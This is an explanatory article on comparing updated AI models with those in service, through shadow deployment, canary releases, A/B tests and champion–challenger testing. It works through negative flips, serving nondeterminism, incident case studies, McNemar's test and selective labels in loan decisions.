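# Shadow deployment and champion–challenger comparison of updated AI models

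## Replacing a model that is already in use

Shadow deployment and champion–challenger testing compare a new version of an AI model with the version already in service, using requests from real users or systems. Banks, search engine companies and language model developers use these or similar methods to decide whether to go ahead with an update. The *champion*, or production model, is the model now in use. Its outputs take effect, for example as the answer a customer receives or the score that decides a loan. The *candidate* is the updated model that may replace it, and it becomes a *challenger* once it competes with the champion under a rule for promotion. *Live traffic* means the requests that the deployed model receives.

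Replacing a model carries a risk that deploying the first one does not, because by the time of an update customers have learned what to ask the old model and programmers have written software that reads its output. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google ships software, attributes most of the company's incidents to pushes of new software or configuration. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example in which fewer answers arrive in the expected format after an update, and the program that parses them starts to fail. This can happen even if the new model is no worse at answering questions.

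### What an update can change

The obvious change is to the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. New weights usually raise the average score, but they can break individual cases at the same time. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term *negative flip* for a case that the champion handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. In one of their examples the older model, asked for the loudest animal on Earth, answers "blue whale" and its successor answers "howler monkey". The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among everything the champion got right:

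negative flip rate = Pr[candidate wrong | champion right]

Suppose the champion answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the candidate answers 850. These totals would be the same whether the candidate corrected 50 of the champion's errors and introduced none, or corrected 130 and introduced 80. In the second case, the negative flip rate is 10%, measured over the 800 questions the champion answered correctly.

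Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Many products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line the company added to its programming tool's system prompt in April 2026, telling the model to keep its messages short. The quality of the code fell, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Two other changes that spring also did not alter the weights. Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, and a caching fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. The three changes affected different users at different times, and from outside they looked like a vague general decline.

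The same weights can also give different answers under different serving software, the programs that run the weights and return answers. Wu and Xu (2026) explain why in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a program adds up a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. That order can depend on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. The resulting difference has no effect on the next token (a word or piece of a word) when one is far more likely than the rest, but it can change the choice when two are nearly tied, and every later token then builds on the changed one. Bugs can also affect answers. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice from Anthropic, traces a month of degraded answers on a small percentage of requests to a bug, and denies that the company ever lowers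 quality on purpose.

Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a deployed configuration as code, data, feature definitions (the rules that turn raw data into model inputs), weights, prompt and execution environment, which together determine the behaviour that users see. By this definition, a change to any of the six makes a new version that is worth comparing with the old one.

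The people who depend on a model may not learn that it has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update hosted models behind an unchanged address and that their release notes rarely cover which behaviours have shifted, so businesses work out the effects afterwards. Other users switch models themselves, with little more care. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes the common practice of changing the model's name in an existing system and assuming that the newer model keeps every old ability.

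### What stored tests can show

Developers normally begin with offline evaluation, in which they run the candidate on a stored set of test inputs and grade its outputs. The candidate's mistakes reach no users. Both models can answer the same questions, so a developer can list each negative flip instead of inferring them from two averages. The test set can also include dangerous requests so rare that a week of live traffic might not contain one. With enough cases, the developer can also state an error rate for a pass. Alenezi calls a release gate statistically sound at level δ if it has a probability of at most δ of accepting a configuration that actually falls short.

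Those guarantees cover only the stored cases, under the conditions in which the developer ran them. Users ask things that nobody thought to store, and what they ask changes over time, so a configuration that passed in March may fall short in June even if it hasn't changed. Test conditions also differ from those in service. Google notes that some defects appear only under heavy load, and Wu and Xu observe that a model evaluated one prompt at a time is slightly different from the model users get when the service batches requests. A stored test also usually ends with the candidate's answer, whereas a live user then replies, gives up or acts on the advice.

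Anthropic's short-message instruction went through several weeks of internal testing without a regression in the chosen evaluations. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one by one, and found a 3% drop in one of them. A wider test set would have caught this fault before release, but a clean offline result is only useful if somebody has picked the right tests. Alenezi cites an interview study of practitioners by Shankar and colleagues whose title includes the words "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

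### The outcome that nobody observes

No experiment can run the ideal comparison, in which both models answer the same request, both answers take effect, and we see which turned out better. If a customer asks a support assistant how to cancel an order and receives the champion's answer, we can observe whether the customer succeeds or comes back to complain, but not what the same customer would have done with the candidate's answer.

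Statisticians describe the problem with a notation of potential outcomes. For request *i*, write Yᵢ(champion) for the result if the champion's output takes effect and Yᵢ(candidate) for the result if the candidate's does. Y can be anything worth measuring, such as 1 for a resolved complaint and 0 for an unresolved one. The average difference over *n* requests is

Δ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(candidate) − Yᵢ(champion)]

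*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* expresses what an experimenter actually sees in a second formula. Let Tᵢ be 1 if the candidate serves request *i* and 0 if the champion does:

Yᵢ = Tᵢ Yᵢ(candidate) + (1 − Tᵢ) Yᵢ(champion)

One of the two terms is always multiplied by zero, so we never observe the result the other model would have produced for that request. We can still estimate the average difference. If chance alone sets Tᵢ, the requests sent to each model are a random sample of all requests, and the difference between the two groups' mean results estimates Δ. *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) states the exact condition, which is that the assignment must be independent of both potential outcomes once the known characteristics of each case are taken into account. An engineer who sends the candidate only easy requests without disclosing it violates this condition.

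Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they have no single output for a given request. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) therefore defines a model's value as an average over requests, the outputs the model might produce for each, and the results that might follow. The goal is still to estimate the difference between the two models' values.

Running the candidate beside the champion produces both models' outputs for the same request, but not always both outcomes. If unit tests decide whether a piece of code is correct, the outcome Y depends only on the output, and anyone can compute it for both models. In lending, medicine or driving, Y depends on what happens after somebody acts, so one of the outcomes remains unknown.

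The notation also assumes that the result of a request depends only on the model that served it. In a counterexample from Google, a client sends two requests in a row. The new version answers the first, and its answer changes what the client writes in the second, which goes to the old version. Assigning each user, rather than each request, to one model prevents this, but users can still influence one another.

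### The methods and their names

Backtests and replay both run the candidate on recorded inputs from past cases. A *backtest* uses cases whose true results are known, and scores the candidate as though it had been in use at the time. Anthropic backtested its code-review tool on the code changes that had introduced the caching fault. *Replay* can be used even if the results are unknown, because developers grade the candidate's outputs themselves or compare them with the champion's.

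*Shadow deployment* runs the candidate on copies of live requests while only the champion's outputs take effect. *Validation of models in production*, Amazon's documentation for customers of its AWS cloud service, describes a version in which the system logs the candidate's responses for comparison and never returns them to the caller.

Other methods put the candidate's outputs to use. An *A/B test* assigns users or cases at random to one of two models and compares the results. It yields real outcomes for both models, though for different users or cases. A *canary release* sends a small share of traffic to the candidate first and withdraws the candidate if problems appear. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas.

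In a *blue-green switch*, operators keep two production environments as alike as possible, prepare the candidate in the idle one, and then switch a router to send all requests there. They keep the champion's environment ready in case they have to switch back. *Rollback* is the return to the champion after a problem, whether through the router or by other means. Alenezi warns that it may have to restore more than the weights, since the older model may also need the older feature definitions and search indexes.

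*Champion–challenger testing* compares the model in use with one or more challengers on real cases, with a rule for when a challenger replaces it. The challenger usually decides a share of the cases itself, though an organisation can also have it score cases without acting on its output. *Interleaving* merges the results of two ranking models, such as two versions of a search engine, into one list and credits each result a user chooses to the model that supplied it. Each user compares both models in a single visit without knowing it.

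| Method | Does the candidate see live requests? | Does its output reach anyone? | Do real outcomes exist for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | No, past cases | No | Only past results, which arose under whoever acted then |
| Replay | No, recorded inputs | No | No |
| Shadow deployment | Yes, as copies | No | No, unless the outcome is the same whichever model acts |
| Canary release | Yes, a small share | Yes, a small share of users | Yes, for that share |
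| A/B test | Yes, those assigned to it | Yes, the users assigned to it | Yes |
| Champion–challenger testing | Yes | Usually, for the challenger's share | Yes, where the challenger decides |
| Interleaving | Yes | Yes, mixed with the champion's | Yes, as choices among its results |
| Blue-green switch | Yes, all of them after the switch | Yes, everyone | Yes, but none for the champion over the same period |
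| Rollback | Not after withdrawal | Not after withdrawal | Only those from before withdrawal |

In practice the categories overlap. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, but *Canary Release* (2014) recommends keeping the two separate, because a canary is meant to detect faults and should finish within minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to gather enough data. A canary limits the harm from a faulty release by sending it only a small share of traffic. In Google's worked example, a release that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic causes failures on only 1% of requests overall. An increase that small can be missed in the service's overall error rate, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version.

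After a full blue-green switch, the new version can only be compared with how the old one performed earlier. Google considers this kind of comparison risky because so much else changes over time. If the release is on a Monday, for example, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day. Running both versions at once avoids this problem, but the traffic can still change during the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds a problem specific to models, which is that a candidate retrained in response to shifting data may have learned from the corrupted part of that data.

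Teams tend to use several methods in sequence. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice, describes the typical sequence as shadow deployment, then a canary, then an A/B test, with blue-green switches for organisations that can afford two production environments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts offline tests, simulation and replay before all of these. It classes shadow mode as passive and A/B testing as active, and recommends delaying active testing on safety-critical networks until the team has bounded the risk.

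### Four different questions

Passing one of these stages shows only what that stage could test. Running the candidate on shadow traffic can reveal many of the crashes, delays and memory problems it would have under real load, before any user sees its output.

Measuring how often the candidate agrees with the champion requires both models' outputs on the same inputs, from either replay or a shadow deployment. This measure treats the champion as the standard, so correcting one of its mistakes lowers the candidate's score, while a candidate that matches every output, mistakes included, scores perfectly. Agreement is therefore a good test when the update should leave the outputs unchanged, as with new serving software for the same weights, but a poor one when the update is meant to improve the answers.

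The candidate is better on average if Δ is favourable. Determining this requires outcomes under both models, or a grader whose verdicts can substitute for those outcomes.

A candidate may cause harms that are too rare to appear in a canary or that affect too few people to change Δ noticeably. Judging its safety also requires a standard from outside the comparison, since a candidate can match a champion that was never safe. Even for ordinary reliability, Google tells operators to check fixed service targets as well as the difference between versions, because the canary and the control can deteriorate together.

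## How shadow deployment works

Requests to a deployed model usually pass through a gateway, a program that receives them from customers' apps and forwards them to the machines running the model. To set up a shadow deployment, engineers have the gateway send a copy of each request to the candidate and log its answer. AWS offers a ready-made version, described in its guide *Shadow tests*, in which the candidate can differ from the champion in its model, in the software around the model or only in the type of machine. Engineers can therefore use the same method to check a security patch or new hardware.

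### Copying requests without affecting users

A gateway can copy every request or only a sample. To sample 5% of conversations, it can use a fixed formula to turn each conversation's ID into an apparently random number between 0 and 100, and copy the conversations whose number is below 5. The formula always gives the same number for the same ID, so the gateway copies either all of a conversation's requests or none of them.

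Copying only a small sample of requests to the candidate model saves computing power but takes longer to reveal rare faults. If a service receives a million requests a day and copies 5% of them, a crash that affects one request in 10,000 will occur about five times a day in shadow, while one that affects one in a million will occur about once every 20 days. A 5% sample also puts less load on the candidate than it will face after release, unless engineers give it proportionally fewer machines.

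*Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a design in which the candidate runs after the champion's answer has been sent, so a slow candidate can't keep a user waiting. The candidate could still slow the champion down by competing for the same processors or database. Engineers can prevent this by giving the candidate its own capacity, setting a time limit and dropping copied requests when it falls behind. They then have to count time-outs as failures, because long and difficult requests are the most likely to time out, and leaving them out of the log would make the candidate look better than it is.

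The delay can also change the candidate's inputs. Suppose a fraud model uses the number of purchases on a card in the past hour. If the candidate looks this up after the champion has approved a purchase, it may count that purchase too, finding four where the champion found three, and the two models may disagree for that reason alone. One solution is to store the values the champion used and pass them to the candidate. This is often practical because, as Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* observes, a shadow model shares most of its input features with the model it shadows. However, the test then no longer covers the candidate's own lookups, so a broken one will go unnoticed until release.

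Engineers also have to stop the candidate from acting. Returning a score does no harm by itself, but many systems then write to a database, charge a card or send an email, and a customer whose request ran through two such systems could pay twice. Engineers usually let the candidate read data but not change it, and replace the payment and email services with stand-ins that record the calls it makes. It is easy to overlook writes that put the candidate's predictions in a shared cache or in the records that feed the champion, and these mean the shadow is no longer separate from the live service.

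These precautions limit what engineers can learn. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), which concerns software that routes tasks through a system of AI agents, recommends a shadow stage in which the new router makes decisions that nobody carries out. Developers can then estimate how often the new router disagrees with the old one, what its choices would cost and how many tasks it covers, but they can't tell whether a task would have succeeded by the new route. An agent that needs a tool's reply before taking its next step is even harder to shadow and requires simulated tools.

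Finally, the system logs both outputs under one request number, along with the model versions, inputs, response times and any errors. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log for Cisco's guardrails, which are filters that block malicious prompts to language models. For each prompt, one table holds the responses of the current and upcoming guardrail versions, with labels from human reviewers and other models. Whether a prompt is an attack doesn't depend on which version judged it, so the same label can be used to score both.

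Labels may arrive minutes or months after the prediction, and the log has to keep both models' outputs until then, which affects privacy. The labels also have to be accurate enough. Swanda and colleagues point out that a guardrail must rarely block harmless prompts, and that labels are useless if their error rate is higher than the one they are meant to measure.

### From dark launches to shadow models

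Web companies tested ordinary software this way first. In a *dark launch*, as Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* explains, developers put a new feature into the production code but hide it from users while they test and improve it. For example, before Facebook released chat in 2008, the pages in users' browsers contacted the chat servers and simulated sending messages without displaying anything.

Twitter later built a tool called Diffy, which sends each request to the old and new versions of a program and reports differences between their responses. According to Microsoft, Diffy's premise is that if the responses are similar for a large and varied enough set of requests, the new version has introduced no faults. That premise is reasonable for a rewritten program, but not for a model update meant to change some of the answers.

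DoorDash, a food delivery company, applied the idea to machine learning as a "dark rollout", in which a model runs on real traffic before it may make live decisions, because the company considered it nearly impossible to write good automated tests for a model. The practice is now routine at some large companies. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that shadow testing covered more than 75% of the company's critical online uses in 2025, when its platform made over 15 million predictions per second at peak. Uber's scoring system also gives credit for teams' own experiments on business results, so the 75% may include tests in which the candidate model affected users.

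### Faults that appear in shadow

Crashes and delays are the easiest faults to find because detecting them requires no labels. Engineers usually describe delays by percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median time, or p50, and 99% finish within the p99. An average would hide a small group of users who wait far too long. Copies of live requests test speed better than stored prompts because they have real lengths and arrive at real intervals. Wu and Xu therefore place a shadow stage after the offline checks.

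Missing inputs are harder to notice. A model may have been trained on records that always included a customer's age, while in service the lookup sometimes fails and the code substitutes a zero. The model still returns a plausible score. Inputs can also differ subtly between training and service, for instance if the training data counted a customer's orders up to midnight and the live system counts them up to the present minute. Uber requires its teams to mark missing values as missing instead of filling in a constant. It also records the averages, percentiles and share of missing values of numeric inputs at training time, and a separate monitoring system compares these with live data. Uber's automatic shadow mode mainly checks for changes in the predictions, so a team that wants to check anything else has to set up its own shadow with its own rules.

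A shift in predictions is easier to interpret in shadow deployment than in ordinary monitoring. If the champion flags 2% of payments as fraud and the candidate flags 5% of the same payments, a change in customers can't explain the difference. Swanda and colleagues use the change in flag rate as one of their release criteria, since a guardrail that suddenly blocks more prompts can interrupt paying customers' work. Equal rates are less informative, because two models could each flag 2,000 of 100,000 payments and have only 500 in common.

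*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) estimates how much a shadow stage adds to isolated testing, based on an experiment with upgrades to components of embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body, such as a robot's). Of the faults detected before activation, isolated tests caught 60% and the shadow stage caught the other 40%. Instability when a component retried a failed step appeared only in the shadow stage, under live timing. The proportions depend on which faults occurred in this experiment. A plausible general explanation for the retry result is that isolated tests rarely reproduce the timing of a busy system.

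### A week in shadow at Roblox

Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users, tested a new search component in a shadow deployment and then in an A/B test. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to turn a player's query into a search plan. The plan contains a cleaned-up version of the query, a classification of what the player wants, related queries, and the attributes the game should or shouldn't have.

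The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, ran in shadow on live traffic for one week. With a cache switched on, Roblox measured a median response time below 200 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile time below 400, and no request failed. If the cache returned stored plans for repeated queries, as caches usually do, the median is a poor measure of how long the model takes to plan a new query. A successful request can also return a plan that the search engine can't use. In offline tests, about 1.1% of this model's plans broke the format rules.

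Choi and colleagues report no measure of search quality from the shadow week. To find out whether players benefited, Roblox had to let the model affect what they saw, which it did in stages. The first stage used only the related queries and left the rest of the search system unchanged. In a four-day A/B test, a random 10% of traffic received results based on these queries and another 10% received results from the existing search. The test counted games that players started from a search and kept playing beyond a minimum time. The number per user was 0.34% higher with the related queries, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests if the change had no effect. The other parts of the plan had also run in shadow during that week, but the A/B test did not cover them.

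### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's postmortem, which attributes the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers then made the problem much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) puts the share at 16% in the worst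 hour, on August 31. A conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users were affected far more than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The other two bugs began in late August. In one, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third bug affected the fast approximate method Anthropic used to pick out the most probable next tokens. A compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. Engineers had exposed the fault by removing an older workaround that hid it. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

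Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its evaluations missed the bugs. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that makes an odd error while writing a program and then corrects it will get full marks on an evaluation that checks only whether the finished program works. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. It also said that detailed user reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

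A shadow deployment would probably have caught the stray characters, since they stand out when the same request runs through both the old and new settings. It might have caught the dropped tokens, given enough requests. It would probably have missed the misrouting, because copied requests sent directly to a candidate don't pass through the faulty routing. Also, few companies would run a shadow comparison for a routine load-balancing change.

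The caching fault of spring 2026, which kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning, would also have been hard to find this way. Anthropic explains that it arose only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Every request Claude Code sent after that included an instruction to delete old reasoning, and a gateway copying those requests would have sent the same instruction to both models.

### Reading the paired outputs

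Suppose a company runs two versions of a yes-or-no classifier on 100,000 live requests and later learns the correct answer to each.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Champion right** | 94,000 | 1,000 | 95,000 |
| **Champion wrong** | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | 95,600 | 4,400 | 100,000 |

The champion gets 95,000 of 100,000 cases right, an accuracy of 95.0%, and the candidate's accuracy is 95.6%. The candidate corrects 1,600 of the champion's errors but gets 1,000 cases wrong that the champion got right (negative flips), for a net gain of 600 cases. The negative flip rate is about 1.05% of the 95,000 cases that the champion got right.

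To judge whether the gain could be due to chance, only the 2,600 cases in which one model was right and the other wrong matter, as the statistician Quinn McNemar showed in 1947. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. We would expect the champion to win about 1,300 of them, with a standard deviation of √(2,600 × ¼), or about 25.5. It won only 1,000, nearly 12 standard deviations fewer. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance. With *b* for the cases only the champion got right and *c* for those only the candidate got right, it is

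(b − c)² / (b + c) = (1,000 − 1,600)² / (1,000 + 1,600) = 360,000 / 2,600 ≈ 138

Equally accurate models would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 138 practically rules out chance.

Now suppose instead that each model had answered a different 100,000 requests, with the same accuracies. The variance of the difference would be the sum of the two separate variances:

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.956 × 0.044) / 100,000 ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻⁷

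With paired data and equally accurate models, the variance of the difference in accuracy is the share of disagreements divided by the number of cases, or 0.026 / 100,000 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The comparable statistic for separate samples is therefore only about 40, and each sample would need about 345,000 requests to match the precision of the paired comparison. Pairing helps because some requests are harder than others. With separate samples, one model may get more of the hard requests by chance. Giving both models the same requests removes this source of error.

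Comparing both models on the same cases can change the conclusion when labels are scarce. With 5,000 labelled cases in the same proportions, only the champion would be right in 50 and only the candidate in 80. McNemar's statistic would be 900 / 130, or 6.9, which is still convincing. Separate samples of 5,000 would give about 2.0, which chance could easily produce. Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If one customer's automated script sent a thousand nearly identical requests, they would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent cases.

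*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to compare language models with compressed copies, which store numbers less precisely to run faster. The paper calculates *b* / (*b* + *c*), the share of disagreements that the original wins. A share above one half means the copy did worse. On about 20,000 benchmark questions, the test could distinguish a drop of 0.3 percentage points from chance.

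Kübler and colleagues also test for damage confined to one kind of task. One compressed model lost 0.11 points overall, which was not significant in the combined test (p = 0.21), but a test based on the worst-affected benchmark gave p = 0.014. Similarly, an update that improves the total can make responses worse for one group of requests, so it helps to make a separate table for each important group.

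### Errors that both models make

Labelling all 100,000 requests is expensive. Having people check only the 2,600 on which the models gave different answers is enough to calculate the difference in accuracy and McNemar's statistic, since both depend only on the disagreements, but it isn't enough to calculate either model's accuracy. When only two answers are possible, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so all 3,400 shared errors are among the 97,400 agreements. A reviewer who reads only disagreements will therefore find just 1,000 of the candidate's 4,400 errors and may conclude that it makes far fewer than it does. When more than two answers are possible, the models can be wrong in different ways, and the reviewer will see those cases but still miss identical errors.

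Reviewers can fix this by also checking a random sample of the cases where the two models agree. In a sample of 1,000, a reviewer would find about 35 errors, which suggests a total of roughly 3,400 among all such cases, plus or minus about 1,100. That estimate is precise enough to show that the candidate shares most of its errors with the champion.

Shared errors are especially likely if one model learned from the other. The teacher model in the Roblox project often dropped important words when it cleaned up a query, so Choi and colleagues had to correct these examples before training the smaller models on them. Otherwise, the new models could have learned the same fault, which would have counted as agreement in a comparison with the teacher.

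Methods that reduce the computation needed for comparisons can also miss errors that the models share. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its choice of words, and found 5,604 that it got either right every time or wrong every time. They recommend dropping such questions when testing for deterioration, since the results rarely change and running them takes computation without adding information. Dropping them almost halves the benchmark and keeps most of the changes, but it also removes the questions that the model always gets wrong, which a developer looking for shared errors would want to keep.

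### Prediction churn and negative flips

*Launch and Iterate* (Milani Fard, Cormier, Canini and Gupta, 2016) discusses *churn*, the share of cases on which two successive models give different predictions. In the example above, churn is 2.6%. A net gain of 600 cases requires churn of at least 0.6%, and the other 2.0% consists of the 1,000 negative flips and the 1,000 corrections that offset them. The paper calls this unnecessary churn and notes that it makes a real improvement harder to measure. If the candidate had gained the same 600 cases without any negative flips, McNemar's statistic would have been 600 instead of 138. The paper's remedy was to train the new model to keep its predictions closer to the old model's.

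Copying everything the old model does would preserve its mistakes too. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the images the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would also get them right. They measured negative flips as a share of all test cases, which in the example gives 1.0% instead of 1.05%.

A business that rents a language model from another company usually can't retrain it in this way, so it has to predict or detect the regressions instead. Sheng and Lu, who gave the example of the loudest animal, found no signal that reliably predicts across different updates which answers will get worse. Swanda and colleagues at Cisco rely on detection. They never alter a guardrail that is in use. They run the new version beside it in shadow, then move customers over gradually, keeping the old version ready in case a customer's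 harmless prompts start to trigger the filter.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

A language model can answer the same question differently on a second run, so engineers need to measure how much the champion's answers vary between runs before they interpret differences between its answers and the candidate's. For ordinary software, Diffy similarly runs two instances of the old program beside the new one and treats differences between the two old instances as noise.

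Kübler and colleagues measured this noise by running one model twice on about 25,000 questions, with the same weights, software and hardware. Between the two runs, 1.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor raised this to 2.4–2.8%, although in theory none of these should affect the answers. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.15 percentage points. The effect can be larger in models that reason at length before answering. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy itself varied by up to 9%.

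Wu and Xu got exactly the same outputs when they reran 25 prompts on an unchanged set-up, though they compared only the first token of each answer. Kübler's result probably differed because the answers were longer and the server changed how it grouped the questions. When Wu and Xu processed prompts in batches of 50 instead of one at a time, the first token changed for 1.0% of the prompts. In their comparisons at the usual 16-bit precision, every change from the reference model occurred among the 39 of 500 prompts for which the two most likely tokens were nearly tied.

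A small number of unstable requests can produce many apparent regressions. Suppose the champion is right half the time on each of 2,000 requests out of 100,000, and consistent on the rest. If it runs twice, about 500 requests will be right the first time and wrong the second, and about 500 will be wrong the first time and right the second. An engineer who mistook the second run for a candidate's would count about 500 negative flips, even though the model had not changed.

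This noise doesn't favour either model in McNemar's test, but it makes the test less sensitive. If 500 of the changes in each direction in the earlier example were noise, the statistic without them would be 600² / 1,600, or 225, instead of 138. Noise also makes the number of changed answers a poor guide to quality. Kübler and colleagues found that two compressed versions of one model each changed about 9% of the scores, but one had lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and the other had lost none.

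Engineers can check whether a particular negative flip is real by running both models on that request several more times, say, ten each. If the champion is right all ten times and the candidate only once, the update has almost certainly made that answer worse. If the champion is right six times and the candidate five, there is no good evidence of a change. Engineers should count only the new runs, because they chose the request for its first result, which may have been due to chance.

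## Outcomes that depend on which model acts

Rerunning both models on a disputed request can confirm that their answers differ, but someone still has to find out which answer was right. That is straightforward only when the truth doesn't depend on which model's output was used. A *closed-loop effect* is a consequence that arises only when people or machines act on a model's output and so change what happens next. A shadow log records these effects only for the champion, because the challenger's output isn't used. This limitation hardly matters in weather forecasting but matters a great deal in driving.

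### Weather forecasts

A weather service can evaluate a candidate model without publishing its forecasts, because the forecasts don't affect the weather. Suppose the service publishes only the champion's forecasts, and for tomorrow the champion gives a 40% chance of rain and the candidate 70%. The service can compare them using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1, no rain counts as 0, and lower scores are better. If it rains, the champion scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the candidate (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. After enough days, the average scores show which model forecasts rain better.

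A forecast doesn't change a storm's path, but it can change how many people are hurt, because people may leave when warned. Shadow forecasts can therefore show which model predicts the path better, but not which one would save more lives.

### Loan decisions and selective labels

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Its data therefore have *selective labels*, which are outcomes recorded only when the acting model or person makes a certain decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017 and, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions may reveal little about alternative decisions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant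 before the court can learn whether that person will fail to appear for trial.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The champion decides, the candidate runs in shadow, and each model approves 600 applicants.

| | Candidate would approve | Candidate would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion approved** | 500 people, 40 defaulted | 100 people, 20 defaulted |
| **Champion refused** | 100 people, outcome unknown | 300 people, outcome unknown |

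Of the champion's 600 loans, 60 went bad, a default rate of 10%. Among the 500 borrowers whom the candidate would also have approved, the rate is only 8%. It is tempting to compare these two figures and choose the candidate, but the candidate would also have lent to 100 people whom the champion refused. If *q* is the share of them who would have defaulted, then

candidate's default rate = (40 + 100*q*) / 600

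The candidate's true default rate could be anything from 6.7%, if all 100 would have repaid, to 23.3%, if none would. The two models have the same default rate at *q* = 20%. If 35 of the 100 would have defaulted, the candidate's true rate is 12.5%, which is worse than the champion's.

The log does record outcomes for the 100 people whom only the champion approved. Of these, 20% defaulted, so the candidate had reason to refuse them. A lender can therefore confirm in shadow that a more cautious candidate avoids bad loans, but not that a candidate finds reliable customers whom the champion turns away, though finding them may be the main reason for building a new model. If the models also set interest rates or credit limits, the lender may not learn how even a borrower whom both approve would have managed on the candidate's terms.

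### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

*Reject inference* fills in outcomes for refused applicants. The crudest version counts all of them as defaulters, which sets *q* to 100% and penalises any candidate that approves people the champion refused. Other versions use a model trained on approved applicants to predict whether the refused ones would have defaulted. In parcelling, analysts sort refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and assume a default rate for each band. If approved applicants in one band default at 15%, an analyst who believes the refused ones are twice as risky will count 30% of them as defaulters, but can't check that belief against the data.

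Extrapolating directly from approved applicants assumes that refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics *X* would have behaved in the same way:

Pr[default | *X*, approved] = Pr[default | *X*, refused]

According to Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, this can plausibly hold if a lender follows its scorecard strictly and documents every change to it. It fails if staff overrule the scorecard for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt. The refused applicants are then riskier than approved applicants who look identical on file.

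*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know more than the records contain, and for certain measures of error it derives a range of possible results instead of a single figure. A range reflects the uncertainty better but may not settle the choice between models. If the lender knows only that *q* lies between 15% and 40%, the candidate's default rate is between 9.2% and 13.3%, a range that includes the champion's 10%.

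Many corrections also require every applicant to have had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people never approve the cases they consider clear refusals. A champion with a strict cutoff causes the same problem, because it leaves no approved applicants below the cutoff to extrapolate from.

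Kozodoi and colleagues propose a different way to evaluate a scorecard. Their method gives each refused applicant a probability of default, usually from an earlier scorecard, and draws a random outcome from it. It then computes the new scorecard's performance on all applicants and averages the results over many draws. They estimate that using this method to choose the share of applicants to approve would raise profit by about 8%. Reject inference had only modest potential to improve the scorecards themselves.

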